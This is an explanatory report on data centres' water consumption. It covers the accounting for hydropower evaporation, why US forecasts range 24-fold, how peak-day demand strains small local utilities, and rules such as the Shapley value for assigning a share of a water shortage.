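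Hydropower makes water footprints especially hard to use in decisions. A reservoir's evaporation depends mainly on its surface area and the weather, so it hardly changes when a data centre buys more electricity from an existing dam. A factor of 50 litres per kilowatt-hour assigns the buyer a share of the dam's total losses, but the river does not lose another 50 litres for each extra kilowatt-hour. If rising demand leads a country to build a new dam, however, that demand does cause additional evaporation.

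The accounting rule can also change which location looks best. By Aczel and colleagues' figures, Sweden's electricity has about a tenth of the average carbon footprint but more than twice the average water footprint. Hong Kong's carbon footprint is 43% above average, and its water footprint is at least 43% below. A company that wanted to save water would choose Hong Kong. If hydropower were counted at 4.32 litres per kilowatt-hour, most of Sweden's disadvantage would probably disappear, and the company could choose the low-carbon grid without using much more water.

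## Why forecasts for the United States differ 24-fold

A national estimate avoids some of the problems of a world average. Researchers have studied the United States more than any other country, but their assumptions still vary enormously. Masanet shows that an analyst using published inputs could forecast that American data centres will consume as little as 0.4 trillion litres of water in 2030 or as much as 9.7 trillion.

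### The Berkeley Lab baseline

The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is a common starting point. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government-funded research centre in California, wrote it at the request of Congress. It estimates that data centres consumed 66 billion litres of water on site in 2023, and that the power plants supplying them consumed nearly 800 billion more. On-site consumption had tripled since 2014, while electricity use had nearly tripled, from about 60 to 176 billion kilowatt-hours.

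The researchers estimated electricity use from the number of servers sold, how long they last and how much power they draw. For cooling water, they simulated 18 combinations of building type and cooling system, each under 50 sets of operating conditions and in the climates of 965 weather stations. They then weighted the results by where data centres are and how operators cool them.

For the water used at power plants, they matched each county with the organisation that balances supply and demand on its part of the grid. Records from individual power plants gave an average of 4.52 litres per kilowatt-hour for data centres, slightly above the 4.35 for all American electricity:

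*176 billion kWh × 4.52 = 796 billion litres*

The on-site figure is less certain than it looks. The simulations assume that cooling systems run as designed, which Shehabi and colleagues acknowledge rarely happens. Some hyperscale operators report much higher water use than the model gives for similar equipment. The report's average WUE, just over 0.36 litres per kilowatt-hour, is also hard to reconcile with its total of 66 billion litres. WUE is defined as water use divided by the computers' electricity alone, which would give about 0.53. The reported average roughly matches the total divided by all the electricity that data centres used.

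For 2028, Shehabi and colleagues projected that data centres would use 325 to 580 billion kilowatt-hours and that hyperscale sites would consume 60 to 124 billion litres of water on site. The water range excludes all other data centres, including colocation centres, where many customers rent space. Applying the projected average WUE of 0.45 to 0.48 to the whole industry gives roughly 110 to 280 billion litres, depending on which measure of electricity the ratio refers to.

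The researchers did not project power plants' water consumption, because the mix of plants will change. If the 2023 average of 4.52 litres per kilowatt-hour still applied, power plants would consume 1.5 to 2.6 trillion litres of water to supply data centres with electricity in 2028.

### What newer estimates have changed

Berkeley Lab has since updated its electricity figures, but not its water figures. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centres used 192 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, at the low end of the lab's earlier projection. It projects 464 billion in 2028, near the middle of the earlier range, and 649 billion in 2030, which would be 11.8% of the country's electricity.

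The largest change on the water side is in power plants' water use. Guidi and Dominici's estimate for hyperscale sites works out at about 1.95 litres per kilowatt-hour, less than half of Berkeley Lab's average, and falls to 1.1 if they exclude evaporation from hydropower reservoirs. They estimate that the hyperscale sites themselves consume 74 billion litres a year.

Hydropower may also account for part of the difference from the estimate by Berkeley Lab, whose report does not explain how it assigns reservoir evaporation to electricity. The two teams also studied different sets of data centres. Both estimates describe recent conditions, so their disagreement does not come from forecasting.

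Newer forecasts of on-site use are higher than Berkeley Lab's projection for 2028. The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* projects 60 to 110 billion gallons in 2030, or about 230 to 420 billion litres. Han, Li and colleagues calculate in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) that data centres' withdrawals in 2030 will equal about 0.6 to 1.1% of the water that American public suppliers withdraw.

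### Two forecasts from published inputs

Masanet built a low and a high case for 2030 to show how much an analyst's choices affect the forecast, and does not present either as likely. Both use the formula from the first section. The electricity figures come from two scenarios by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation. The other inputs are the lowest and highest national averages in the studies Masanet reviewed.

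| | Low case | High case | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer electricity (billion kWh) | 295 | 612 | 2.1 |
| WUE (litres per kWh) | 0.22 | 2.5 | 11.4 |
| PUE | 1.04 | 1.75 | 1.7 |
| Water intensity of electricity (litres per kWh) | 1.11 | 7.6 | 6.8 |

The two sums, in billions of litres, are:

*Low: 295 × (0.22 + 1.04 × 1.11) = 405*

*High: 612 × (2.5 + 1.75 × 7.6) = 9,670*

On-site consumption is about 65 billion litres in the low case and 1,530 billion in the high case. Power plants account for the remaining 340 billion and 8,140 billion litres, or 84% of the total in both cases.

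Neither result fits well with other estimates. The low total for 2030 is less than half of Berkeley Lab's estimate for 2023. On-site consumption would not have grown, although the computers would use more than twice as much electricity. The high total, for the United States alone, is larger than the United Nations University's worldwide figure of 9.3 trillion litres. Its on-site part is more than double Rystad's highest worldwide forecast for 2030.

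### How much each input contributes

The table below changes one input at a time to show which inputs matter most. The third column starts from the low case and raises one input to its high value. The last column starts from the high case and lowers one input to its low value.

| Input changed | Values | Low case becomes (billion litres) | High case becomes (billion litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 405 | 9,670 |
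| Computer electricity | 295 or 612 | 841 | 4,661 |
| WUE | 0.22 or 2.5 | 1,078 | 8,274 |
| PUE | 1.04 or 1.75 | 638 | 6,367 |
| Water intensity of electricity | 1.11 or 7.6 | 2,397 | 2,719 |

The water intensity of electricity has the largest effect on both the low and the high forecast. Raising it makes the low forecast almost six times as large, and lowering it cuts the high forecast by 72%.

WUE varies more than any other input, but lowering it reduces the high forecast by only 14%, because most of the water in that forecast evaporates at power plants. Of all the inputs, WUE has the largest effect on how much water data centres take from local supplies. It accounts for an 11-fold difference in on-site consumption, and differences in electricity use double that.

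PUE has a smaller effect, but it also widens the gap between the two cases beyond that in the original electricity scenarios. Smith and colleagues put EPRI's range at roughly 390 to 800 billion kilowatt-hours for whole data centres, which implies a PUE of about 1.3 at both ends. Using 1.04 for the low case and 1.75 for the high case changes the totals to 307 and 1,071 billion. If both cases kept a PUE of 1.3, the high forecast would be about 15 times the low one instead of 24.

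### Where the extreme inputs come from

The high water intensity, 7.6 litres per kilowatt-hour, is based on data from 1995 to 2000. Masanet traced it from a 2025 article by Jha and colleagues to a 2016 Berkeley Lab report, and from there to a 2003 paper by Torcellini and colleagues that used those data. A forecast for 2030 that uses this figure therefore assumes that power plants will use water at the same rate as they did at least 30 years earlier. The figure is also higher than Masanet's consumption range for any type of thermal power plant, so it probably includes a lot of reservoir evaporation.

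The low value of 1.11 comes from Guidi and Dominici and describes the 2026 grid, excluding hydropower. Masanet applied it unchanged to 2030. Much of the nearly sevenfold difference may therefore come from whether and how researchers count reservoirs, rather than from how much water they expect power plants to use.

The high WUE and PUE also come from Jha and colleagues and the 2016 report. They assume that most data centres will still cool their racks with air in 2030 and remove the heat by evaporating water. Even on that assumption, a national average WUE of 2.5 is hard to believe. With a PUE of 1.75, a data centre produces up to 1.75 kilowatt-hours of heat for each kilowatt-hour its computers use, and removing all of it by evaporation takes about 2.6 litres of water. For the average to reach 2.5, nearly every American data centre would have to evaporate water all year round.

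A PUE of 1.75 would also reverse a long improvement. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that the national average fell from 1.6 in 2014 to 1.4 in 2023, as companies moved their computing into larger, more efficient buildings.

The low WUE and PUE come from a study of AI servers by Xiao and colleagues (2025), which assumes a large shift to advanced liquid cooling. A WUE of 0.22 is plausible for the most efficient operators, since Microsoft already reports 0.27. But Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to use only 55% of data centres' electricity in 2030. They put the average PUE at 1.36 for all data centres and 1.136 for those that serve AI, so a PUE of 1.04 looks too low even for AI.

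Researchers also disagree about how liquid cooling will affect water use. Shehabi and colleagues expected it to help raise the average WUE slightly by 2028. In their model, some liquid-cooled racks send their heat to dry coolers and others to cooling towers. To estimate the WUE of a data centre with liquid-cooled racks, an analyst therefore needs to know which of these it uses.

Masanet's high case has old, inefficient buildings that use a lot of both water and electricity, and the low case has new technology that uses little of either. Neither case follows the usual trade-off between the two, which *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) also describes. The water and electricity values in each case do at least come from the same source, so they describe the same kind of data centre.

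### Why electricity forecasts differ

The twofold range in computer electricity is narrower than the range in the wider literature. According to Masanet, EPRI collected nine recent forecasts of how much electricity American data centres will use in 2030, which ranged from 235 to more than 1,000 billion kilowatt-hours. If the electricity forecasts differed fivefold, the water forecasts could differ more than 50-fold.

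The forecasts depend heavily on how many AI chips companies will buy. The International Data Corporation, a market research company, has cut some of its chip shipment forecasts for 2030 by as much as half since Berkeley Lab's 2024 report, according to Smith and colleagues. Over part of the same period, it raised its revenue forecasts because it now expects companies to buy fewer but more powerful chips.

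How companies use the chips matters as well. Smith and colleagues tested four changes to their central forecast of 649 billion kilowatt-hours.

| Assumption | Electricity in 2030 (billion kWh) |
|---|---|
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 |
| AI chips last four years instead of five | 590 |
| Central forecast | 649 |
| 15% more custom-designed AI chips | 664 |
| AI servers draw more power when idle, and those answering users' requests are busier | 782 |

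Combining the most extreme assumptions gives a range of 521 to 843 billion. The largest single change is to the assumed workload of servers that run finished AI models for users. Berkeley Lab's 2024 report assumed that these servers worked at 40% of their capacity on average. After talking to industry experts, Berkeley Lab lowered this to about 20% by 2030, but it still has almost no measurements to check the figure against.

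Even a careful range of forecasts can miss a change in technology. In 2016, Berkeley Lab expected data centres' electricity use to stay flat until 2020 if trends continued. It did not foresee the growth of AI, and its later estimates for 2018 to 2020 are higher than every scenario in the 2016 report.

### How well 31 studies explain their estimates

Masanet scored each of the 31 studies from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong) on each of the 22 criteria. The scores depend partly on one researcher's judgement, and Masanet co-wrote two of the studies, the Berkeley Lab reports of 2016 and 2024. But the reasons for every score are public, so others can check them.

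Of the studies, 48% gave a range or several scenarios, 16% discussed uncertainty but gave only single figures, and 36% did neither. Openness about hydropower received the lowest average score, 1.2, because 85% of the studies that covered power plants did not explain how they counted reservoirs. Only three studies described how they divided evaporation between electricity and a reservoir's other uses, and two of those did not state whether they used gross or net evaporation.

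Many researchers also used inputs that did not match the places, years or technology they were studying, or gave too little information to tell. This was true of 80% of the studies for WUE, 76% for PUE and 67% for the water intensity of electricity. In one study, the data behind some power plant figures could be up to 56 years older than the forecast's last year.

Comparisons with everyday water use were often misleading too. Of the eighteen studies that made them, only seven cited a source and compared like with like, such as consumption with consumption.

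The studies are also less independent than their number suggests. Masanet traced the on-site water figures in the 27 studies that estimated direct use:

- Ten used simulations that go back to a model that Lei and Masanet published in 2020.
- Ten used values that go back to two estimates from 2016.
- Three used figures that operators had recently reported or advertised.
- Four did not disclose their source.

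If several of these studies use the same WUE, it may come from a single source. Peer review does not reliably catch this problem. The article by Jha and colleagues was peer-reviewed but received the lowest mark on 14 of the 22 criteria. The study by Xiao and colleagues, which supplied the low WUE and PUE, received the highest mark on 16 of the 21 criteria that applied to it. The two ends of the 24-fold range therefore do not deserve equal weight, although a good study of AI servers can still be a poor guide to all data centres.

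### Which inputs better evidence could narrow

Estimates of WUE and PUE should be the easiest to improve, because operators can measure both. Masanet recommends that governments require companies to report them for individual sites, along with water inputs, consumption and cooling technology. Researchers would then know which buildings use cooling towers, but they would still have to predict how companies will cool the data centres they have not yet built.

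Newer records could replace the 1990s data on power plants. The amount of reservoir evaporation assigned to electricity depends on the choice of accounting method, so measurements alone cannot settle it. Researchers could agree on one method, or publish their results with and without hydropower, as Guidi and Dominici do.

Electricity forecasts will remain uncertain because they depend on future demand for AI. Measuring how busy AI servers are, and how much power they draw when idle, would still reduce the uncertainty. In Smith and colleagues' tests, changing those two assumptions alone raised the forecast by 20%.

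The range is already much smaller with inputs that have better support. The calculation below combines the updated Berkeley Lab range for electricity in 2030 and its average PUE of 1.36 with the WUE that the laboratory projected for 2028. For power plants, it uses the averages from Guidi and Dominici and Shehabi and colleagues, 1.95 and 4.52 litres per kilowatt-hour. Dividing 521 and 843 billion kilowatt-hours by the PUE gives 383 and 620 billion for the computers. In billions of litres, the results are:

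*Lower: 383 × (0.45 + 1.36 × 1.95) = about 1,200*

*Upper: 620 × (0.48 + 1.36 × 4.52) = about 4,100*

The upper figure is about three and a half times the lower one. Most of the remaining difference comes from the water intensity of electricity, for which both values describe recent power plants. If wind and solar farms supply a larger share of electricity by 2030, consumption could fall below this range. On-site consumption would be about 170 to 300 billion litres, roughly three to five times Berkeley Lab's estimate for 2023.

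## What one data centre can take from a local water system

American data centres get most of the water they use on site from local utilities. About 50,000 utilities supply American communities year-round, and some 40,000 of them serve no more than 3,300 people each, according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*. A volume that is tiny compared with the national total can therefore be more than a town can spare. The data centre's demand on the hottest day matters more here than its annual use.

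### Why the hottest day matters most

A utility has to size its treatment plants, pumps and pipes for the day when customers use the most water, and keep some capacity in reserve for fires and long heatwaves. Engineers plan with a peaking factor, which is water use on that day divided by use on an average day. Excluding data centres, a town's customers together usually have a peaking factor of 1.5 to 2.5. Han and colleagues estimate from utility records and planning documents that the factor is about 3 to 10 for data centres, with some sites outside that range.

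The factor depends on the cooling system. Cooling towers evaporate water all year, so their factor is only a little over 2. Dry coolers that spray water in hot weather use much less over the year, but they use nearly all of it in a few weeks. A large data centre in West Des Moines, Iowa, withdrew 4.3 times as much water in its busiest month as in an average month. Han and colleagues multiplied this by 1.5, the minimum allowance for day-to-day variation in regulatory guidance, and got a daily factor of about 6.5.

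Microsoft's data centre in Racine County, Wisconsin, is an extreme case. It needs cooling water for at most 480 hours a year and uses only about 87,000 litres a day on average, as much as 80 American homes. But Microsoft asked for a supply of 2.6 million litres a day, enough for about 2,300 homes, which gives a peaking factor of 30. The utility has to be able to deliver that amount even though the data centre will rarely use it.

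Storage tanks can cover a few hours of high demand, but not weeks of it during a heatwave, when residents also water their gardens most.

Han and colleagues estimate that 100 megawatts of computers with evaporative cooling need 1.9 to 9.5 million litres of water capacity a day, and more in hot climates. In the last national survey, from 2006, utilities serving 10,000 to 50,000 people averaged about 3.2 million litres a day of spare treatment capacity. Those serving more than half a million people averaged about 36 million litres a day.

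If data centres keep using as much water per kilowatt-hour as in 2024, they will need 2.6 to 5.5 billion litres a day of new capacity by 2030, at a cost of $7 billion to $58 billion. This total adds up peaks that will fall on different days in different places, so comparing it with New York City's average supply of about 3.8 billion litres a day makes the demand look larger than it is.

### An index for ten sites

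Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, compare the peak demand of ten American data centres with the capacity of the utilities that serve them. Their Water Consumption Impact index is the share of a utility's maximum daily output that one data centre would consume on its busiest day:

*index = average daily withdrawal × share consumed × peaking factor ÷ utility's daily capacity*

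In the table, withdrawals and capacities are in millions of litres a day.

| Site | Operator | Average withdrawal | Peaking factor | Utility capacity | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, Indiana | Meta | 4.8, modelled | 6.3, modelled | 17.4 | 134% |
| Council Bluffs, Iowa | Google | 14.6, reported | 6.5, from another site | 113.6 | 60% |
| Mayes County, Oklahoma | Google | 11.5, reported | 2.5, assumed | 37.9 | 57% |
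| The Dalles, Oregon | Google | 4.8, reported | 2.2, measured for its supply zone | 17.0 | 49% |
| Douglas County, Georgia | Google | 4.6, reported | 2.5, assumed | 30.3 | 31% |
| Racine County, Wisconsin | Microsoft | 0.09, planned | 30, planned | 7.6 | 27% |
| Botetourt County, Virginia | Google | 7.6, reserved | 2.5, assumed | 106.0 | 14% |
| Midlothian, Texas | Google | 2.3, reported | 2.5, assumed | 136.3 | 3.5% |
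| Memphis, Tennessee | xAI | 3.8, outside estimate | 4.5, assumed | 976.6 | 1.3% |
| Henderson, Nevada | Google | 3.7, reported | 2.5, assumed | 3,406.9 | 0.2% |

The calculations for the highest and lowest sites are:

*Lebanon: 4.81 × 0.77 × 6.3 ÷ 17.4 = 1.34, or 134%*

*Henderson: 3.73 × 0.576 × 2.5 ÷ 3,407 = 0.0016, or 0.2%*

The two data centres withdraw similar amounts of water on average. The share of local capacity they use differs mostly because the system that supplies Henderson can deliver almost 200 times as much water as Lebanon's.

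Meta is still building the Lebanon data centre, so nobody has measured how much water it uses. Han and colleagues estimated its average withdrawal by assuming that a one-gigawatt campus would use 0.20 litres per kilowatt-hour, like Meta's existing American sites. They then divided the 30.3 million litres a day that the city has promised Meta by this average to get the peaking factor of 6.3. Akinade and colleagues multiply the estimated average by the peaking factor, which cancels out the average. Their result is therefore 77% of the promised supply divided by the capacity of the city's present system.

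The district where Meta is building is not due to have all of its promised new supply, 94.6 million litres a day, until 2031. The data centre cannot take more water than the city can now deliver, although Akinade and colleagues write that it "already exceeds host capacity". They put the index at 25% when it is measured against the new supply, which is still a very large share for one customer.

The Henderson figure is firmer because Google reported the site's withdrawal and consumption for 2024, and only the peaking factor is an assumption. Even a factor of 30 would raise the index to 1.9%. However, the index is based on the capacity of two treatment plants that serve the whole region around Las Vegas, so it does not show whether the pipes near the data centre could carry more.

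Several figures in the middle of the table are less reliable. Google's 7.6 million litres a day in Botetourt County is the capacity it has reserved for the first phase, so multiplying it by 2.5 probably counts the peak twice. Without the multiplication, the index is 5.5%. Akinade and colleagues do not name the utility for the Wisconsin site. They give it a capacity of 2 million gallons a day, which is about what Han and colleagues report as the spare capacity of Port Washington, a different Wisconsin town where another company is building. If they used Port Washington's figure by mistake, the 27% is far too high.

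The index also understates the load on pipes and treatment plants, because it measures only consumption. Using withdrawals instead raises Lebanon's figure from 134% to 174% of the present system, and from 25% to 32% of the new supply.

The effect of the utility's size is clearest in Northern Virginia and the surrounding Potomac basin, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The data centres there consume about 57 million litres on a peak day. The three big utilities that serve the Washington area can deliver about 3 billion litres a day, so the index for the whole cluster is only 1.9%. Data centres still account for up to 12% of the region's water consumption in summer, when the river is lowest.

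### Council Bluffs, a large site with disclosed use

Google publishes the annual water use of most of its data centres, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young reviews the figures. In 2025 the Council Bluffs campus withdrew 6.6 billion litres and consumed 5.1 billion, according to the firm's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*. The campus accounted for about 13% of withdrawals by all Google data centres. It withdrew 1.1 billion gallons (4.2 billion litres) in 2021, according to Trellis, so its withdrawals rose by almost 60% in four years.

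On an average day in 2025, the data centre withdrew 18 million litres of water, nearly as much as all the city's households would use. At the American average of 303 litres per person per day, the city's 63,000 residents would use about 19 million litres at home.

These figures can also be used to check the 60% that Akinade and colleagues calculate for the site. They had no peaking factor for Council Bluffs, so they used the 6.5 from West Des Moines, where another company's data centre relies on water mainly in summer. With that factor, the campus would have needed 118 million litres on its peak day in 2025, more than the city's two treatment plants can produce. Unless the campus has another supply, its real factor must be lower. With the 2.2 from The Dalles, the index for 2025 would be about 27%.

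Google's disclosure is one of the most detailed in the industry, but it omits peak-day use, so it does not show how much one data centre can take from a local water system. Ernst & Young's review gives only limited assurance, which involves much less checking than a full examination. Where Google has no meter readings for wastewater, it estimates the discharge and uses that estimate to calculate consumption.

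### Too little water or too little capacity

A town can run short of water because its river or aquifer holds too little, or because its treatment plants and pipes cannot deliver enough. The Dalles, in Oregon, lies on the Columbia, one of the largest rivers in North America. Akinade and colleagues cite an estimate that a 250-megawatt data centre there would take a negligible share of the river's flow in a drought. But the city can supply only 17 million litres a day, and Google's data centre site uses a large part of that.

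Phoenix has the opposite problem. Its canals and treatment plants can deliver plenty of water, but the same data centre would take 43% of the drought flow left after 30% is set aside for the ecosystem. Henderson is also in a desert, so its index of 0.2% does not show that the region has water to spare.

Building more capacity solves the problem only where there is enough water, and it can take a long time. The Dalles wants to expand its supply by enlarging a reservoir on federal land, which requires federal approval. In Botetourt County, the water authority can supply Google's first 7.6 million litres a day, but an increase to 30 million would require a new source, which can take 20 years or more to find and bring into service. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked in 2025 for about 23 million litres a day, which the local system could not provide.

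### Disputes in Uruguay and Chile

Google planned a data centre in Uruguay that would have used 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day. The country was then in its worst drought in seven decades, and the public strongly opposed the plan. Google won approval after redesigning the data centre to use air cooling. The original design would have used less than half as much water as the Council Bluffs data centre withdraws, but during the drought it would have competed with households for drinking water.

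In 2024, a Chilean environmental court partly overturned Google's permit for a data centre near Santiago. Google already runs another data centre in Quilicura, on the city's northern edge. According to Ernst & Young, that site withdrew just over 1 billion litres of water in 2025 and consumed about half, compared with 77% in Council Bluffs.

Google has also changed its plans in Sweden, which has far more water. Its new data centre in Horndal will use air cooling instead of water from a nearby lake. PPC Land describes the change as a response to concerns residents had raised years earlier.

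### What residents object to

Residents' complaints are partly about money. Newton County's water rates are set to rise by 33% over two years, compared with the usual increase of about 2% a year, unless the county finds outside funding for new capacity. Data centres account for only part of the increase, because the new capacity will also serve other growth, but households will help pay for a system that a few very large customers have made necessary.

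They also fear losing the water their town would need to grow. Botetourt County acknowledges in its own records that supplying the full 30 million litres a day would limit the water available for other development. A data centre may reserve the spare capacity before new households and small businesses arrive, even if it uses that capacity for only a few weeks a year.

Both problems are harder to judge because companies and local governments have withheld water figures as trade secrets. Citizens' groups in South Carolina and Wisconsin have had to go to court or use public records laws to get the figures.

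More than 70% of Americans oppose the construction of a data centre near them, and water is only one of the reasons, according to a Gallup survey that Quartz (2026) cites. Half of the respondents mentioned the effect on environmental resources, and one in five specifically mentioned water.

### How well the operators' replies hold up

In The Dalles, one company takes about a third of the city's water. Operators often point out that they use little water overall. Google, for example, notes that American data centres use less than 1% of the water that Americans put on their lawns. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks data centres are draining the country, but it does not show how much they take from a particular city.

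Some data centres cool with treated wastewater instead of drinking water. Amazon does this at 24 locations, and Google in Douglas County, Georgia. This reduces demand on the drinking-water plant, so the index of 31% for Douglas County probably overstates the site's effect on the drinking supply. Using wastewater does not necessarily leave more water in the river, because towns downstream may already depend on that wastewater.

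Suppose a town withdraws 100 million litres a day and returns 88 million to the river after treatment. A data centre takes 20 million of the treated water, evaporates 15 million and returns the rest. The town's drinking supply is unaffected, but people and ecosystems downstream receive 73 million litres instead of 88 million. If the town were on the coast and its wastewater flowed into the sea, the same arrangement would take little or no water from other users. Reclaimed water is still uncommon in data centres. Han and colleagues found that about 94% of the water one of the largest operators uses in its American data centres is fit to drink.

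Dry cooling directly addresses the residents' complaint, because a data centre that never evaporates water places almost no load on the local water system. The extra electricity it needs matters most on hot afternoons, when the grid is already under strain. Company figures suggest that evaporative cooling cuts electricity demand in peak summer conditions by 10 to 35%.

Generating the extra electricity can also use water, but usually somewhere else. Guidi and Dominici find that on-site cooling puts the most pressure on dry basins in the west and south-central United States, while water use at power plants is concentrated in a few grid regions, often in the east. Three of the 24 grid regions in their study account for 59% of that power-plant water use. A dry town can therefore benefit greatly from dry cooling even if total water consumption hardly falls. Their estimates apply the same on-site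 water use per kilowatt-hour to every data centre, so they reflect where companies have built and can't be used to compare how efficiently individual sites use water.

Many data centres described as air-cooled still use water in hot weather. Amazon cools with air 90% of the time, according to TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year*. That keeps the yearly total low, but if the other 10% falls in a few very hot weeks, the utility must provide about ten times the average daily amount during those weeks. Meta expects the Lebanon campus to use no water for most of the year but has secured 30.3 million litres a day.

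Companies increasingly offer to pay for the water and sewage capacity they need. Microsoft agreed to spend $25 million on water and sewage works in Leesburg, Virginia, and Amazon has pledged up to $400 million in Louisiana. Where there is enough water, such payments can protect residents from higher bills and may leave the town with a better system.

How well a town is protected depends on the contract. In Lebanon, a state loan fund is financing $560 million of new water supply. Han and colleagues estimate that Meta's share of the new water and wastewater capacity is worth about $270 million, but they do not establish how much of that Meta will pay. They propose that companies become "pipe neutral" by adding as much capacity as they reserve, which would leave the town's existing reserve for other users. Even if a company pays for new capacity, the town can't use it until it is built, which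 will take about six years in Lebanon.

Operators also pay for replenishment projects, which restore wetlands, repair leaks or help farmers use less water. Google's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* states that the company's projects replenished 7.7 billion gallons (29 billion litres) in 2025, or 78% of the fresh water it consumed. Google aims to replenish more than it consumes by 2030.

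Google (2026) explains in its list of 165 projects that this goal applies "on average" across its offices and data centres. A large surplus in one basin can therefore make up for a deficit in another, where the residents gain nothing. Google reports that 87% of the fresh water it withdrew in 2025 came from sources at low or medium risk of depletion or scarcity. The other 13%, from sources at higher risk, matters most here. Replenishment is also measured as a yearly volume. A restored wetland may help a river recover, but it does not help a treatment plant produce more water on a hot day. Repairing leaks in the same town's pipes can help on such a day, because it frees capacity in the system the data centre uses.

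### Moratoriums and disclosure rules

Water Foundation reports that local campaigns led to the cancellation of 20 proposed American data centres, worth more than $41 billion in investment, in the first quarter of 2026, and that more than 100 new campaigns began in the same quarter. The foundation writes for water campaigners and their funders, and its count includes campaigns about electricity, noise and tax breaks as well as water. The cancelled projects were less than 1% of the nearly 3,000 data centres in development in the United States. Other counts may differ depending on whether they include projects that companies delayed, moved or redesigned.

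By early 2026, legislators in at least 11 US states had introduced bills for a moratorium, a temporary ban on new data centres, and dozens of cities and counties had passed one. Ireland and the Netherlands have also restricted new construction, although in Ireland the main constraint is electricity. A moratorium gives a town time to find out how much water a project needs and to negotiate terms, but the developer may build in a place with weaker rules instead.

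Some authorities have set conditions instead. Quartz reports that Phoenix and the nearby cities of Mesa and Avondale have capped industrial water use and require developers to secure extra supplies. West Des Moines Water Works said in 2022 that it would consider new data centres only if they used technology that substantially reduced their peak demand. The utility's problem is peak demand, which could still be very high under a cap on annual use.

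Disclosure rules mostly do not cover peak water use. The European Union's reporting rule and a German law both cover water usage effectiveness (WUE), though the German law sets no binding limit. California and Texas require reports of water use. WUE is an annual average per unit of computing, so an operator can improve it while taking more water if it adds computers faster than its water use grows.

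A data centre's peak water use per kilowatt-hour can be far higher than its annual average. Microsoft reported an average water usage effectiveness (WUE) of 0.14 litres per kilowatt-hour for its Northern Virginia data centres in 2023. Han and colleagues estimate a planned peak of about 1.15, roughly eight times as high, based on the water that Leesburg has allocated to Microsoft's campus there. They recommend that companies report each site's highest daily WUE, as well as its withdrawals, consumption and discharge on the peak day.

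## What share of a water shortage can be assigned to data centres

A data centre's share of a water gap depends on the rule used to divide the gap, and reasonable rules give very different answers. The gap results from everyone's consumption together, so nobody can attribute particular litres of it to one user. A town can more easily compare a data centre's peak demand with the capacity of the town's treatment plant.

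### Dividing the worldwide volumes by the gap

The simplest calculation is to divide an estimate of data centres' worldwide water consumption by 457.9 cubic kilometres, Rosa and Sangiorgio's yearly total of local monthly water shortages.

| Estimate | Volume (km³ a year) | Divided by the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Le and Selvaraju: cooling, 2025 | 0.222 | 0.05% |
| Le and Selvaraju: cooling, 2030, without further savings | 0.644 | 0.14% |
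| IEA: cooling, electricity and chips, 2030 | 1.2 | 0.26% |
| United Nations University: electricity, 2030 | 9.3 | 2.0% |

Xylem and Global Water Intelligence's figure of 23.7 cubic kilometres does not belong in this table, because it measures withdrawals.

None of these percentages is a true share of the gap, because the gap estimate covers 2001 to 2010 while the data centre volumes are for 2025 or 2030. Data centres also consume much of their water in places and months that have no gap, and that water adds nothing to the total gap.

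The ratios are still useful as upper limits, because a litre that a data centre evaporates can add at most one litre to a shortage. If Le and Selvaraju's figure for 2025 is right, cooling accounted for at most 0.222 cubic kilometres of that year's gap.

Rosa and Sangiorgio's separate 2026 study of data centre sites allows a rough correction for location. About 10% of the sites face scarcity for one to four months a year, 9% for five to eight, and 6% for nine or more. If every site used the same amount of water every month, 9 to 15% of the cooling water would evaporate where and when there was a gap. That is 20 to 34 billion litres, or less than 0.01% of the global gap. The real figure is probably higher, because data centres evaporate the most water in hot weather, when gaps are also common.

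The ratio is larger for the United States, which has 39% of the data centres in the 2026 study but only 12% of the world's gap. Berkeley Lab estimates that American data centres used 66 billion litres of water on site in 2023, which is 0.12% of the country's gap of 53.8 cubic kilometres. Adding the nearly 800 billion litres that power plants consumed to supply them with electricity raises the share to 1.6%.

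### Four ways to divide a gap of six

A hypothetical example shows how much the rule matters. Suppose a basin's rivers and aquifers can supply 100 units of water a year without harm. Farms consume 90 units, a city 15 and a data centre 1. The total is 106, so the gap is 6.

| Rule | Farms | City | Data centre | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | 5.09 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 6 |
| By order of arrival (farms, city, data centre) | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
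| Average over every order of arrival | 2.83 | 2.83 | 0.33 | 6 |
| "But for" | 6 | 6 | 1 | 13 |

The data centre's part ranges from 1% to 17% of the gap, although nobody disputes any of the measurements.

Under the proportional rule, the data centre accounts for 1/106 of the gap because it uses 1/106 of the water. This rule suits an authority that wants all users to save the same percentage. If all three users cut their consumption by 5.7%, the gap closes and the data centre uses 0.06 less.

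Order of arrival matters to a council that is deciding whether to approve a new project. The farms took 90 when 100 was available, so they caused no gap. The city then raised the total to 105, which opened a gap of 5, and the data centre added 1 to that gap. But if the data centre had opened before the city grew, it would have added nothing to the gap, even though it would use the same amount of water today.

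The Shapley value, named after the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley, removes this dependence on timing. A user's Shapley value is the average amount that user would add to the gap across every possible order of arrival.

| Order of arrival | Farms add | City adds | Data centre adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farms, city, data centre | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Farms, data centre, city | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| City, farms, data centre | 5 | 0 | 1 |
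| City, data centre, farms | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Data centre, farms, city | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Data centre, city, farms | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2.83 | 2.83 | 0.33 |

The Shapley value, which is meant to divide a joint result fairly, assigns the farms and the city equal parts of the gap. The farms use six times as much water, but there is no gap unless both are present. The result also depends on how users are grouped. If the 90 units belong to nine separate farms that use 10 each, the data centre's part falls from 0.33 to 0.09 units, and each farm is assigned 0.59, the same as the whole city.

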